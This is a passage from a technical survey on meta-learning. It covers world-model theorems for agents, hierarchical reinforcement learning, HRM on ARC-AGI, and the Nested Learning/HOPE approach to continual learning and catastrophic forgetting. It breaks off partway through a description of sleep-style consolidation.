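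$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose a push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. In the proof, the agent must bet either that at most $k$ of 100 pushes will open it or that more than $k$ will. A competent agent picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches when $k$ is near 30, so we can estimate the probability from the switching point. For goals of 101 steps, the error in this estimate is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model.

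They tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does badly enough on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the agent appears competent at them.

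Two later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, if $\delta$ is below one half. The result even covers an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, only the agent's first choice requires knowledge of the probabilities, and it can move at random afterwards. The result might not hold if the agent were rewarded for speed.

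*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of test goals. It shows that the agent must keep track of the differences those goals test, but doesn't have to track any others. If no test depends on an object's colour, the agent can ignore colour. The result also doesn't guarantee that the agent knows what would have happened if it had acted differently on the same occasion.

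These theorems support the idea that broad competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but they don't favour any way of acquiring it. An engineer could write the model by hand, or gradient descent could find it with or without an outer loop. The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and Everitt warn that even if an agent needs a causal model to succeed, simple rewards may not be enough to teach it one. If two symptoms always occur together in the training data, the data alone may not be sufficient to determine which causes the other, whatever the training method.

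A meta-learner must therefore learn much of the model in its inner loop. An agent that enters an unfamiliar environment can't already know its transition probabilities, but its memory or weights must contain them by the time it can reliably achieve long goals there. Even an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of these probabilities. A good prior reduces how many the agent has to learn from experience, but only to the extent that the new environment resembles the old ones, for example if pushing works the same way in every room.

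## Does a hierarchy beat a flat learner?

If pushing an object works the same way in every room, an agent should learn it once and keep it. A skill hierarchy stores reusable skills like this separately, and an extra learning loop could select which skills to keep. But a flat learner with two loops could also store them in its weights. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that a flat policy, which picks each action afresh, can already be optimal when the agent sees the full state of its environment. In that case, any advantage of hierarchy must come from faster learning or better generalisation. A fair test would give both learners the same number of parameters, the same training tasks and the same amount of computation, but few experiments do all three.

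### Skills that tasks share

Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, combined a skill hierarchy with meta-learning. Their method, MLSH, has a set of low-level skills, each of them a small network that turns observations into actions. A high-level chooser picks a skill at regular intervals, and that skill controls the agent until the next choice. All tasks share the skills, but each task gets its own chooser. Training repeats four steps:

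1. Draw a task and give the chooser random weights.
2. Let the agent act for a while and update only the chooser. For this update, picking a skill counts as one action, and everything that happens until the next choice counts as its result.
3. Keep collecting experience, but now update the skills too. Each skill learns only from the stretches in which it was in control.
4. After a fixed number of updates, discard the chooser, keep the skills and draw a new task.

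The chooser learns in the inner loop and the skills learn in the outer loop, so MLSH has a two-layer policy but no third learning loop. On a new task, only the chooser has to learn, and it makes far fewer decisions than there are steps. In the robot experiments, it made five choices in an episode of 1,000 steps.

The second step, the warm-up, matters because the skills adapt to whatever the chooser does. Suppose the goal is at either 0 or 10 on a line, and the penalty is the squared distance from it. If an untrained chooser picks between two skills at random, each skill serves both goals equally often. The best place for both skills to go is 5, with a penalty of 25 every time. Once the chooser has learned where the goal is, one skill can specialise in 0 and the other in 10, and the penalty falls to zero. When Frans and colleagues left out the warm-up in a similar task, both skills moved towards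 the same goal at first and separated only gradually.

MLSH's stated aim is to maximise reward over the agent's whole time on a task, including time spent training the chooser, but its skill updates raise reward only within single episodes. Frans and colleagues assume that the warm-up finds a nearly ideal chooser, and concede that this is sometimes false. The method could therefore favour skills that work very well with a trained chooser but take a long time to learn to use.

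The table shows the rewards in two tests of transfer.

| Test | MLSH | One policy trained on all tasks | New policy from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walks, then turns and crawls | 14,333 | 6,055 | −643 |
| Four-legged robot crosses an obstacle course | 193 | – | 0 |

The humanoid had practised walking and crawling as separate tasks before the first test, and the four-legged robot had learned to walk to the top or the right edge of its world before the second. The obstacle course ran from the bottom left to the top right and gave a reward only at the end, which the new policy never reached. A learner that chooses between, say, two skills ten times per episode has only 1,024 sequences to try. But these skills suited the course unusually well, and the new policy had no earlier training, so its failure is evidence for transfer in general, which a flat learner might also achieve.

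The policy trained on all tasks is a fairer comparison, and MLSH earned more than twice as much reward as that policy on the humanoid test. In a simpler test, the agent saw two points and got a reward for being near one of them, without being told which. The shared policy and an RL² agent both went to the same point every time. RL² could in principle have tried one point and then switched to the other, so its outer loop had again failed to find a strategy that its memory could hold. MLSH also had an advantage unrelated to hierarchy, because it kept adjusting the chooser's weights on each task, while RL² had to rely on its memory. Frans and colleagues report no comparison between methods of equal total size and computation.

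### How much of the benefit is exploration

Nachum and colleagues looked for the cause of such gains. They tested three hierarchical methods, one based on MLSH, on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, the robot had to push a block aside to reach its target. The hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made little or no progress in the same 10 million training steps.

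The first experiments varied how long each high-level choice lasted, separately for exploration and for training. In training, any length above a single step worked about as well as any other. Longer-lasting choices helped exploration on three of the four tasks, but even agents that chose again at every step often made some progress.

They then trained a flat agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, as long as it learned from rewards summed over several steps. Most of the advantage therefore came from the experience rather than from how the hierarchical agent learned from it. Finally, they gave flat agents two simple exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, which made them competitive with the hierarchical ones.

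An agent can cover more ground by sticking with each choice for several steps, even if it has learned no skill. In a random walk of 100 steps left or right, an agent typically ends up about 10 steps from where it began. If it sticks with each random direction for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away over the same 100 steps.

The result weakens the case for hierarchy, but it comes from agents that learned one task at a time. Skills are most likely to help when an agent can reuse them on new tasks, which these experiments didn't test. The agents also trained for the same number of steps, so they had equal experience but may have used different amounts of computation.

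### When an agent can recover shared skills

Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent can find shared skills in its training tasks and how much those skills help on a new task. Their example has four rooms with gates between them. Each task has its own goal and its own set of open gates, but moving around inside a room always works the same way. Their theorem requires the environment's states to form clusters, like the rooms, where an action's effects can differ between tasks only at exits, such as stepping through a gate. A skill is a way of reaching a particular exit from wherever the agent entered the cluster.

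The agent has to discover where the exits are, which requires differences between tasks that are large enough to measure and training tasks that reveal every exit. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a good policy has no reason to approach a closed gate. An agent that merely solves its tasks therefore sees each gate only when it is open and never notices that the gate can close.

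The proposed algorithm gets around this with what Chua and colleagues call optimistic imagination. The agent first solves every training task and thoroughly explores one of them. It then plans again for a task it has already solved, assuming that each action works as well as it did in the most favourable task. If the new plan leads through a gate that was open in another task, the agent goes there, finds the gate closed and records an exit. For this to work, every exit must matter in at least one task. In addition, as long as some exits remain undiscovered, the optimistic assumption must noticeably improve the best plan for some task.

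When the differences between tasks are small and therefore take many steps to measure, the main term in the number of training steps is proportional to $TKS$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, $K$ the number of exits and $S$ the number of states. Checking each of $A$ actions in every state would make this term proportional to $TS^2A$. With 100 states, 4 actions and 8 exits, the two terms are 800 and 40,000 per task.

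On a new task, the theorem limits regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, it grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H^2\, H_{\mathrm{eff}}\, W\, L\, M\, N}.$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of exits on the best route, $W$ is the greatest distance the agent has to travel within a cluster, $L$ is the number of entrances, and $M$ is the largest number of exits from one cluster. The total numbers of states and actions do not appear, because the agent already knows how to move inside each cluster. The best policy also has to end up in a single cluster and stay there. If movement within clusters is unreliable, the agent may lose a little reward in every episode.

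In an extreme case, the agent must search a branching tree in which one leaf, the same in every task, is slightly more likely than the others to lead to the reward. For a tree of depth $W$, an agent that doesn't know the hierarchy can have about $2^{W/2}$ times as much regret as one that does, or roughly 1,000 times as much at a depth of 20.

However, the learner that does so badly keeps nothing from the training tasks. A flat meta-learner could also skip the search by storing the position of the best leaf in its weights. The proof therefore supports transferring the right knowledge, and shows that hierarchical structure can make this knowledge easy to find. It does not show whether a flat meta-learner would need more training to find it.

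### One planner for several bodies

Hierarchy is more obviously useful when the agent's body changes, because robots of different shapes can share a goal but need different movements to reach it. In *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their method to separate goals from movements. They trained an agent that was little more than a moving mass on four kinds of task: moving forwards or backwards at a target speed, and reaching a target position ahead or behind. The agent learned to infer the kind of task from its last 48 steps and to set intermediate targets.

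Meng and colleagues then froze this knowledge and reused it on four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a cheetah-like runner and a four-legged "ant". Each body had its own controller, trained separately to follow commands. During use, only one small module kept learning. It predicted how long the body needed to carry out each command.

At the end of an episode, the system's tracking error was 94.75% to 99.79% lower than that of four earlier methods, including RL². The system needed 38 million interaction steps in total across all four bodies. MELTS, one of the earlier methods, needed 160 million because it had to relearn both the tasks and the movements for each body.

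This is good evidence that reuse saves data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. The designers chose where to divide the system, supplied task labels in training, and gave the controllers a curriculum that started with slower speeds and shorter episodes. The rule that sets each command also uses the target speed or position. If the agent receives that target instead of inferring it, it has information that the other methods must work out from rewards.

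The method also assumes that a task's goal makes sense without referring to the body, as in "move at two metres a second". Meng and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on the details of a particular hand or gripper. The shared planner does not teach a robot to walk either. The controllers for the hopper and walker needed about 3,000 rounds of training to become stable, ten times as many as the controllers for the other two bodies.

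### Layers among the tasks

Tasks can also form a hierarchy. *Meta-Learning with MAML on Trees* (Garcia, Freddi and colleagues, 2021) describes TreeMAML, which arranges tasks in a tree and lets related ones share part of their adaptation. Early gradient steps pool information from large clusters of tasks, and later steps follow the branches down to individual tasks. If ten related tasks have five examples each, a pooled step can use 50 examples instead of five. TreeMAML outperformed MAML on artificial problems whose tasks formed a hierarchy. Pooling unrelated tasks can worsen performance, so the benefit depends on finding the right tree. A clustering algorithm can try to infer it from the tasks.

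Zou and Feng dealt with a different difficulty. A network that has learned to sort images into five classes has too few outputs for a task with twenty. Their method divides each five-class training task into smaller ones, for example with two, three and four classes. The model adapts to one of these and then to the next larger one. With $\theta_T$ for the parameters after adapting to task $T$, and $\theta_{h\to h+1}$ for those after adapting to the $h$-th size and then the next, the outer loop minimises

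$$\sum_T \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_T) + \sum_h \mathcal{L}_{T^{h+1}}(\theta_{h\to h+1}).$$

The first sum is MAML's usual objective, and the second rewards adapting to a change in form. Each size has its own output layer, and a small extra layer helps adjust the features to the next size. Despite its name, Hierarchical Meta Learning has only two nested loops, because a single outer loop minimises both sums.

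The table shows accuracy with one labelled example per class, after training on five-class tasks. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, miniImageNet contains varied photographs, and SUN2012 contains scenes.

| Test tasks | MAML | Hierarchical Meta Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 classes | 98% | 98% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes | 79.5% | 85% |
| Omniglot, 50 classes | 56.8% | 71.2% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes | 46.3% | 46.6% |
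| miniImageNet, 10 classes | 22.2% | 28.8% |
| SUN2012, 5 classes | 49.9% | 48.6% |
| SUN2012, 10 classes | 32.5% | 39.5% |

In these tests the method helped only when the number of classes changed. On five-class miniImageNet tasks with five examples per class, it was slightly worse than MAML (60.4% accuracy against 62.9%). On a regression problem it did better than MAML throughout. With five outputs, 19% of the initial error remained after five gradient steps, compared with 44% for MAML. With twenty outputs, 42% remained, compared with 60%.

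The extra layer explains only a small part of the gain, since the method without it still did much better than MAML. But each training task involves several adaptations, so the method does more computation per task than MAML. It was also trained on tasks with different numbers of classes, while MAML was trained only on five-class tasks. The gain could come from this variety rather than from the order of the tasks. A comparison with MAML trained on a mixture of two- to five-class tasks would have been more informative, but Zou and Feng did not include one.

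### Several experts instead of one starting point

MAML uses one starting point for every task, but a system could also keep several and choose between them. In the design that Hihn and Braun (2020) present in *Hierarchical Expert Networks for Meta-Learning*, a selector examines a summary of a task's examples and assigns the whole task to one of several small networks, called experts. Training maximises

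$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{1}{\beta_1} I(X;M) - \frac{1}{\beta_2} I(A;X\mid M),$$

where $U$ measures success. The other two terms charge for information, the first for what the selector uses to match an input $X$ to an expert $M$, and the second for what the expert uses to turn the input into an answer $A$. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the prices. An expert that handles only similar tasks can get by with less information, so the charges encourage specialisation. Sharing tasks evenly and without ambiguity among 16 experts would take 4 bits per task, and the trained selector used a little over 3. *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, also by Hihn and Braun (2020), applies the same principle within a task, by assigning individual examples to experts.

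The next table gives accuracy on Omniglot. The task was to determine whether a character belonged to a given class, so guessing would be right half the time. A small network has one convolutional block, a basic unit of image-processing networks, and each expert is this size.

| Examples of the class | One small network, ordinary training | 16 small experts | MAML, small network | MAML, usual network |
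|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% | 99.2% |

Dividing the tasks worked much better than ordinary training. With five examples, however, the 16 experts did worse than the small MAML network, even though together they have many more parameters. MAML with its usual network beat them in every row. Adding experts adds little computation during use because only one works on each task, but the table doesn't include a single network with the same total size as the 16 experts. These results don't support replacing a good flat learner with a hierarchy of small ones.

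### Adding a third learning loop

None of these systems has a third nested loop. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with three and tested whether the network needed the middle loop. In each trial, a network of 70 artificial neurons received two signals in succession, each either 0 or 1, and had to output 0 or 1. The correct output depended on the task. In one task, the network had to repeat the first signal, and in another it had to output 1 only if the signals were 1 and then 0.

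The loops ran at different speeds and stored information in different places. Within a trial of one simulated second, the network held the signals in its neural activity. Over a lifetime of 400 trials, it learned one task by changing its connections. Over 1,000 generations, an evolutionary algorithm improved the network's inborn connections and how readily each could change. The algorithm scored each network by its average error in the last 100 trials of its life.

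The total strength of the connections was $W + \Pi \odot P$. Evolution set the inborn weights $W$ and the plasticity $\Pi$, and the learned part $P$ started at zero in each lifetime. The symbol $\odot$ means that each connection's plasticity multiplies its own learned part. During a trial, small random disturbances nudged the neurons. After the trial, the learning rule changed $P$ by

$$P \leftarrow P + \eta R H,$$

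where $H$ is a fading record of these nudges and the inputs that accompanied them, $\eta$ is a fixed rate, and $R$ is minus the error. Each connection therefore moved away from the nudges that came before a mistake, in proportion to the size of the mistake.

Two binary signals can occur in four combinations, so there are 16 possible yes-or-no tasks. Miconi held out the task of saying whether the two signals were the same, along with its opposite, and evolved the networks on the other 14. A single threshold on a weighted sum of the signals can solve any of those 14 tasks but neither of the held-out ones, so the held-out task was a harder test than its similarity to the others suggests.

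Before evolution, the networks learned little during their lifetimes. Afterwards, they could learn the held-out task from signals and rewards alone. The learning rule worked only in networks that evolution, the outer loop, had already shaped. When Miconi replaced evolution with a single lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks, performance on the held-out task stayed at chance.

When Miconi switched off the changes to connections, only evolution and neural activity remained, as in RL². This two-loop version learned neither the training tasks nor the held-out task, even when the held-out task was made easier. It failed again with twice as many neurons, which gave it about twice the parameters and computation of the successful three-loop network. This is the only comparison in this section in which the flat learner had the larger budget and still lost.

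The difference could instead have come from memory, because thousands of changeable connections can store far more than 70 neurons can. Miconi therefore let only the connections among ten neurons change. This gave the network about 175 places to store information, compared with 150 in the enlarged two-loop version. The restricted network still learned the held-out task, though less efficiently and with more noise.

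The result is impressive for such a small system, but it doesn't show that two loops can't solve the task. In this kind of network, activity fades within about a tenth of a second unless the neurons sustain it, and the two-loop version had to hold everything it learned in that activity for 400 trials. Miconi did not test an LSTM, which has memory cells built for this purpose. He also trained both versions by evolution, because sending gradients back through 20,000 time steps seemed infeasible. Gradient descent over shorter lifetimes might have found a two-loop solution.

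Shorter lifetimes should be possible because each task is just a table of four answers. A learner that remembered the right answer to every combination it met would need only about eight random trials, on average, to see all four. Miconi acknowledges that the fastest loop is more learning to memorise than learning to learn. If holding two signals for less than a second doesn't count as learning, the system is an ordinary two-loop one whose inner loop changes connections. In the earlier step-size example, a third loop helped on familiar tasks but hurt performance on an unfamiliar one. Miconi's experiment shows, on a very small scale, that an added loop can also help with an unfamiliar task. Larger networks whose parts learn at different speeds, such as the HOPE model, are designed mainly to remember for longer.

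### Layers of computation

A different sort of hierarchy attracted much more attention in June 2025, when Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had solved 41% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only 27 million parameters. The model has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, which take turns updating a shared internal state. A refinement loop then feeds the result back in until the model produces a stop signal.

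HRM's hierarchy consists of computations rather than learning loops. Its weights stay fixed while the modules run in turn, and neither module learns how the other should learn. HRM is therefore only indirectly relevant to nested meta-learning, but researchers can use it to test whether a layered network solves puzzles better than a flat one.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) found that the hierarchy mattered little. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The analysts then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and kept the rest of the setup the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, and with only one round of refinement, the two did equally well. HRM also used more computation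 than the transformer, which may explain part of its small lead.

Refinement made a much larger difference. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the single-round score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

HRM also transferred little of what it learned from one puzzle to another. It trains on the worked examples of the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on their hidden answers, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifying code was absent from training. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from its training, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%. Much of its apparent general reasoning therefore came from fitting each puzzle's examples separately.

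In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM can fail even a puzzle with a single empty cell. They trace this to its design, which assumes, wrongly, that once the model reaches a solution, further rounds will leave it there. They also found that its answers don't improve evenly from step to step, which is hard to reconcile with a planner steadily guiding a faster worker towards the solution.

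## Can the learning last beyond one context?

Miconi's networks learned a task by changing their connections, but lost those changes at the start of each new lifetime. RL² clears its memory before each new maze, and a language model loses whatever it worked out in a conversation when the context ends. Byrnes, Sutton and Javed think a general learner must keep changing its weights during use, while other researchers expect long contexts and written notes to provide most of the lasting memory it needs.

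*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. Similarly, a language model can use what it learned in training and whatever is in its context, but nothing moves from the context into the weights.

### Quick change and stable memory

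The obvious remedy is to keep training the weights while the model is in use, but that risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old. A model with two weights can show how this happens. It answers an input $(x_1, x_2)$ with $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 0. It first learns to answer 3 to the input (1, 0), which takes one gradient step of size 1 on half the squared error and leaves the weights at (3, 0). It then takes one step towards answering 5 to the input (0.6, 0.8).

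| Size of the second step | Answer to the first input (should be 3) | Answer to the second input (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 3.48 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.92 | 5 |

Learning the new answer with the full step ruins the old one, and the small step preserves the old answer but leaves the new one mostly unlearned. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) presents splitting the weights into fast and slow ones as a practical way to balance adaptability and stability.

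The model forgot the first lesson because the second contained no information about it. Its two weights could fit both lessons, since the values (3, 4) give both right answers. Training it on the two in turn would shrink its error on the first by 64% each round. Two weights, however, usually couldn't fit a third lesson as well. Large models can face both problems, because old training data may be unavailable and even a large network has limited capacity. Behrouz and colleagues emphasise capacity, describing forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a network of limited size.

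### Ordering a network by how often its parts change

*Nested Learning* treats every part of a model as an associative memory, which maps keys to values as a dictionary maps words to definitions. An ordinary layer fits this description during training, because each gradient step stores a link between an input and the error that the layer's output caused. The description also fits momentum, the running record of past gradients that many training algorithms use to smooth their steps.

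The clearest example is linear attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the network computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$ by multiplying its input by three trained matrices. Linear attention, a cheaper variant, stores the keys and values together in one matrix $M$ and reads from it with the query:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t.$$

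Now take the loss $\mathcal{L}(M) = -\,v_t \cdot (M k_t)$, which is low when the memory responds to the key with something that points in the direction of the value. Its gradient with respect to $M$ is $-v_t k_t^\top$. One gradient step of size 1 therefore gives

$$M_{t-1} - \nabla\mathcal{L}(M_{t-1}) = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top,$$

which is exactly the linear-attention update. Each token the model reads triggers one step of an inner loop, and the outer loop is the ordinary training of the three matrices.

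The choice of loss affects what the memory recalls. With the two inputs above as keys and the two answers as values, linear attention ends with $M = (6, 4)$ and recalls 6 and 6.8 instead of 3 and 5, because its loss always falls as the response grows. Using half the squared error as the loss gives the bottom row of the table. Ordinary attention avoids this interference by storing every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text.

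Behrouz and colleagues then rank the parts of a model by how often they update. A transformer has parts only at the two extremes. Attention adapts to every token, so they assign it an infinite frequency. The feedforward layers, which store knowledge from training, have a frequency of zero once training ends. They describe pretraining as in-context learning whose context is the whole training set, and they attribute the amnesia to the lack of any transfer between attention and the feedforward layers.

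### The HOPE model

HOPE, the model that Behrouz and colleagues built on these ideas, adds memories with speeds in between. It replaces a transformer's single feedforward layer with a chain of them, called a continuum memory system. Block $\ell$ of the chain collects gradients for $C_\ell$ tokens and then makes one update:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_\ell; x_t).$$

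To see what different intervals do, suppose that every update replaces a tenth of a memory's content with new material.

| Interval between updates | Old content left after 100 tokens | Old content left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.003% | almost none |
| 10 tokens | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 35% |

Each slower memory takes ten times as long to forget, but it forgets in the same way, and it contains nothing from the tokens since its last update. Chaining fast and slow blocks can help because a slower block may retain what a fast one has overwritten. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this knowledge can later return to the fast block, since training connects the blocks' starting points.

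HOPE's other component replaces attention and extends Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory that learns as the model reads. In linear attention, the matrices that produce keys and values stay fixed after training. In HOPE, small networks produce the keys and values, set the step size, and determine how much old content to retain, and all of these networks change as the model reads. Each one also generates its own learning targets, similar to the self-referential networks that Schmidhuber proposed and Kirsch developed. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. This component has a more flexible learning rule than the chain but less capacity. A variant called HOPE-Attention combines the chain with ordinary attention.

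### What HOPE could remember

For the continual-learning tests, Behrouz and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, gave the feedforward layers different update speeds, and trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. The models kept ordinary attention, so the results are evidence about the chain of memories but not about self-modification.

In one set of tests, the models had to classify short texts while new classes kept arriving. The texts were requests to a digital assistant (150 classes), questions from bank customers (77) and descriptions from Wikipedia (70). HOPE was the most accurate on all three. It beat the same Llama models given the same extra training but with their layers unchanged. It also beat elastic weight consolidation, which restrains changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA, which relies on an external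 learner.

In another test, models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and then translate phrases into English. When the languages were presented separately, HOPE matched or beat ordinary in-context learning. When they were presented one after the other, the ordinary model's scores fell almost to their level without the material. HOPE's scores improved with each added memory, and with three extra memories they nearly matched the ordinary model's scores on separate languages. This is the paper's best evidence that slower memories protect earlier learning, though the sequence included only two languages.

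Behrouz and colleagues also trained models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens to find items hidden in long texts. The table gives the models' success rates, in per cent, for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Model | One number | One long random identifier | One of several similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.2 | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| HOPE-Attention | 94.4 | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| HOPE | 78.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |
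| Titans | 75.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| RWKV-7 (a recurrent network) | 12.6 | 5.8 | 9.6 |

HOPE beat the other models that lack attention but scored far below the transformer when the text contained several similar items. HOPE-Attention differs from the transformer only in its chain of memories. Across 18 combinations of task and text length, it scored higher than the transformer in 11 and lower in six. It led by 11 to 24 points on the easiest task, but the gaps on the other tasks were never much more than three points. The chain therefore added little to recall within a context, where attention already stores every token.

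On BABILong, a test with questions about facts scattered through very long texts, HOPE still performed well at 10 million tokens, while Titans declined quickly after 1 million. GPT-4 had failed by 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. But HOPE and Titans, both small models, had first trained on the test's format, and GPT-4 had not. Behrouz and colleagues warn that small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without that training.

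HOPE with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In a similar comparison, removing the chain lowered the score by less than one percentage point, while holding fixed the part that produces values lowered it by three. Self-modification thus contributed more to ordinary language ability than the slower memories did. It may also help a model track a changing state. HOPE always judged correctly whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, while a transformer scored 46% on one set of strings and 0% on another.

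All these models are small by current standards, and Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general.

### Speeds of memory and levels of learning

*Nested Learning* presents adding levels as a new way to make models more capable, alongside adding layers. But it counts momentum as a level, so a network trained on one task with a standard momentum-based algorithm already has two levels. Training this way isn't meta-learning, because no loop trains across tasks to improve how another loop learns. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its levels belong to the optimisation procedure, whereas in classical multi-level optimisation the problems themselves form a hierarchy.

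Levels are nested, in the sense used for MAML with a learned step size, only if each loop shapes the faster one inside it. HOPE's slow blocks learn over longer stretches of text than its fast ones. But while the model is in use, all the blocks learn to reduce the same kind of prediction error, and the slow blocks aren't trained to make the fast ones learn better.

The paper describes a version that would qualify, in which each block learns the starting point of the next faster block, and the faster block returns to that starting point whenever its own stretch of text ends. This would be MAML stacked several levels deep. In a simpler version, a single outer loop learns all the starting points together. HOPE's equations pass tokens through the blocks one after another, as the simpler version does, and the ablations don't compare the two. The self-modifying component shapes how other parts learn,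 but the same outer loop trains it. HOPE is therefore best described as a two-loop meta-learner whose inner loop has memories that update at different speeds.

People chose those speeds, but an outer loop could learn them. *A gradient of complementary learning systems emerges through meta-learning* describes networks that learned how fast each layer should change. Higher layers ended up changing faster than lower ones, which settled early. The primate brain has a similar gradient from the sensory cortex to the hippocampus.

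In *Dynamic Nested Hierarchies*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose letting the number of levels change too. Their method adds a level when a measure of poor adaptation exceeds a threshold, removes a level that contributes little to the gradient, and speeds up updates where errors are large. They report better continual learning than with fixed levels. They also prove an upper bound on how far the system stays from a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. One term in the bound doesn't shrink as the system runs longer, and it grows with the square of the largest shift in the data. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the data changes quickly, and it doesn't cover whether the system remembers old tasks.

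### Tests by other groups

Other groups have examined parts of HOPE's design. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own version of Titans because the original code wasn't public and the description was ambiguous. Their version didn't always beat established methods, which they attribute to processing text in chunks, a shortcut HOPE also uses. The memory component did consistently improve on attention alone, though. *Decision Titan* (2026) applied Titans to reinforcement learning from recorded experience, using an outside group's code that covered only two of the three Titans designs.

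The self-modifying component got a closer test in September 2026, when Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted it for images. They found that the original update could make training unstable, and the algebra explains why. Each memory $M$ learns to respond to the key $k$ with its own response to the value $v$, so its error is $Mk - Mv$. If the memory is a matrix, the whole update becomes a multiplication:

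$$M \leftarrow M\big[\alpha I - \eta\, k k^\top - \eta\,(k - v)\,k^\top\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of old content to retain and $\eta$ is the step size. If the bracket enlarges $M$, the larger memory helps produce the next key, value and step size, and the growth can feed on itself.

With single numbers in place of matrices, and with $k = 1$, $v = -2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the bracket equals −1.1, so every update flips the memory's sign and makes it 10% larger. If these values stayed the same for 100 updates, the memory would grow nearly 14,000-fold.

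Peng and colleagues limit the step size in two ways. A smooth cap keeps the last term small when $k$ and $v$ differ a lot, and a second limit restrains the other two terms. They prove that the memory then never grows. In the example, the cap reduces the step size to about 0.033 and the bracket to about 0.77. When they removed the cap from the full image model, its calculations broke down early in training. Removing the second limit did not affect accuracy.

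At 22 million parameters, the stabilised model classified 82.3% of test images correctly, compared with 81.8% for the best rival that also learns while it processes an image. Without self-modification, when only the stored content could change, accuracy fell to 81.7%. The gain is small, and it isn't evidence of lasting memory, because the memories restart with every image. The fix might also be unsuitable for long use. Because $M$ can never grow and this version of the update adds nothing to it from outside, it can't regain any size it loses. If $M$ kept 0.77 of its size at each update, almost nothing would be left after 100 updates.

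### Consolidation during sleep

The table of update intervals suggests that slower memories delay forgetting but don't prevent it. Some of HOPE's creators now make the same point about their model. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, write that HOPE postpones forgetting while using the same capacity, and that a model also needs periods without new input in which to consolidate what it has learned. Their procedure begins whenever a fast block is due for an update:

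1. Compute the block's new weights, but don't use them yet.
2. Add a small set of new weights to the next slower block. Train only these, so that the model with the updated fast block imitates the model as it was before the update.
3. Switch to the new weights, and clear any small sets that earlier rounds had added to the fast block.

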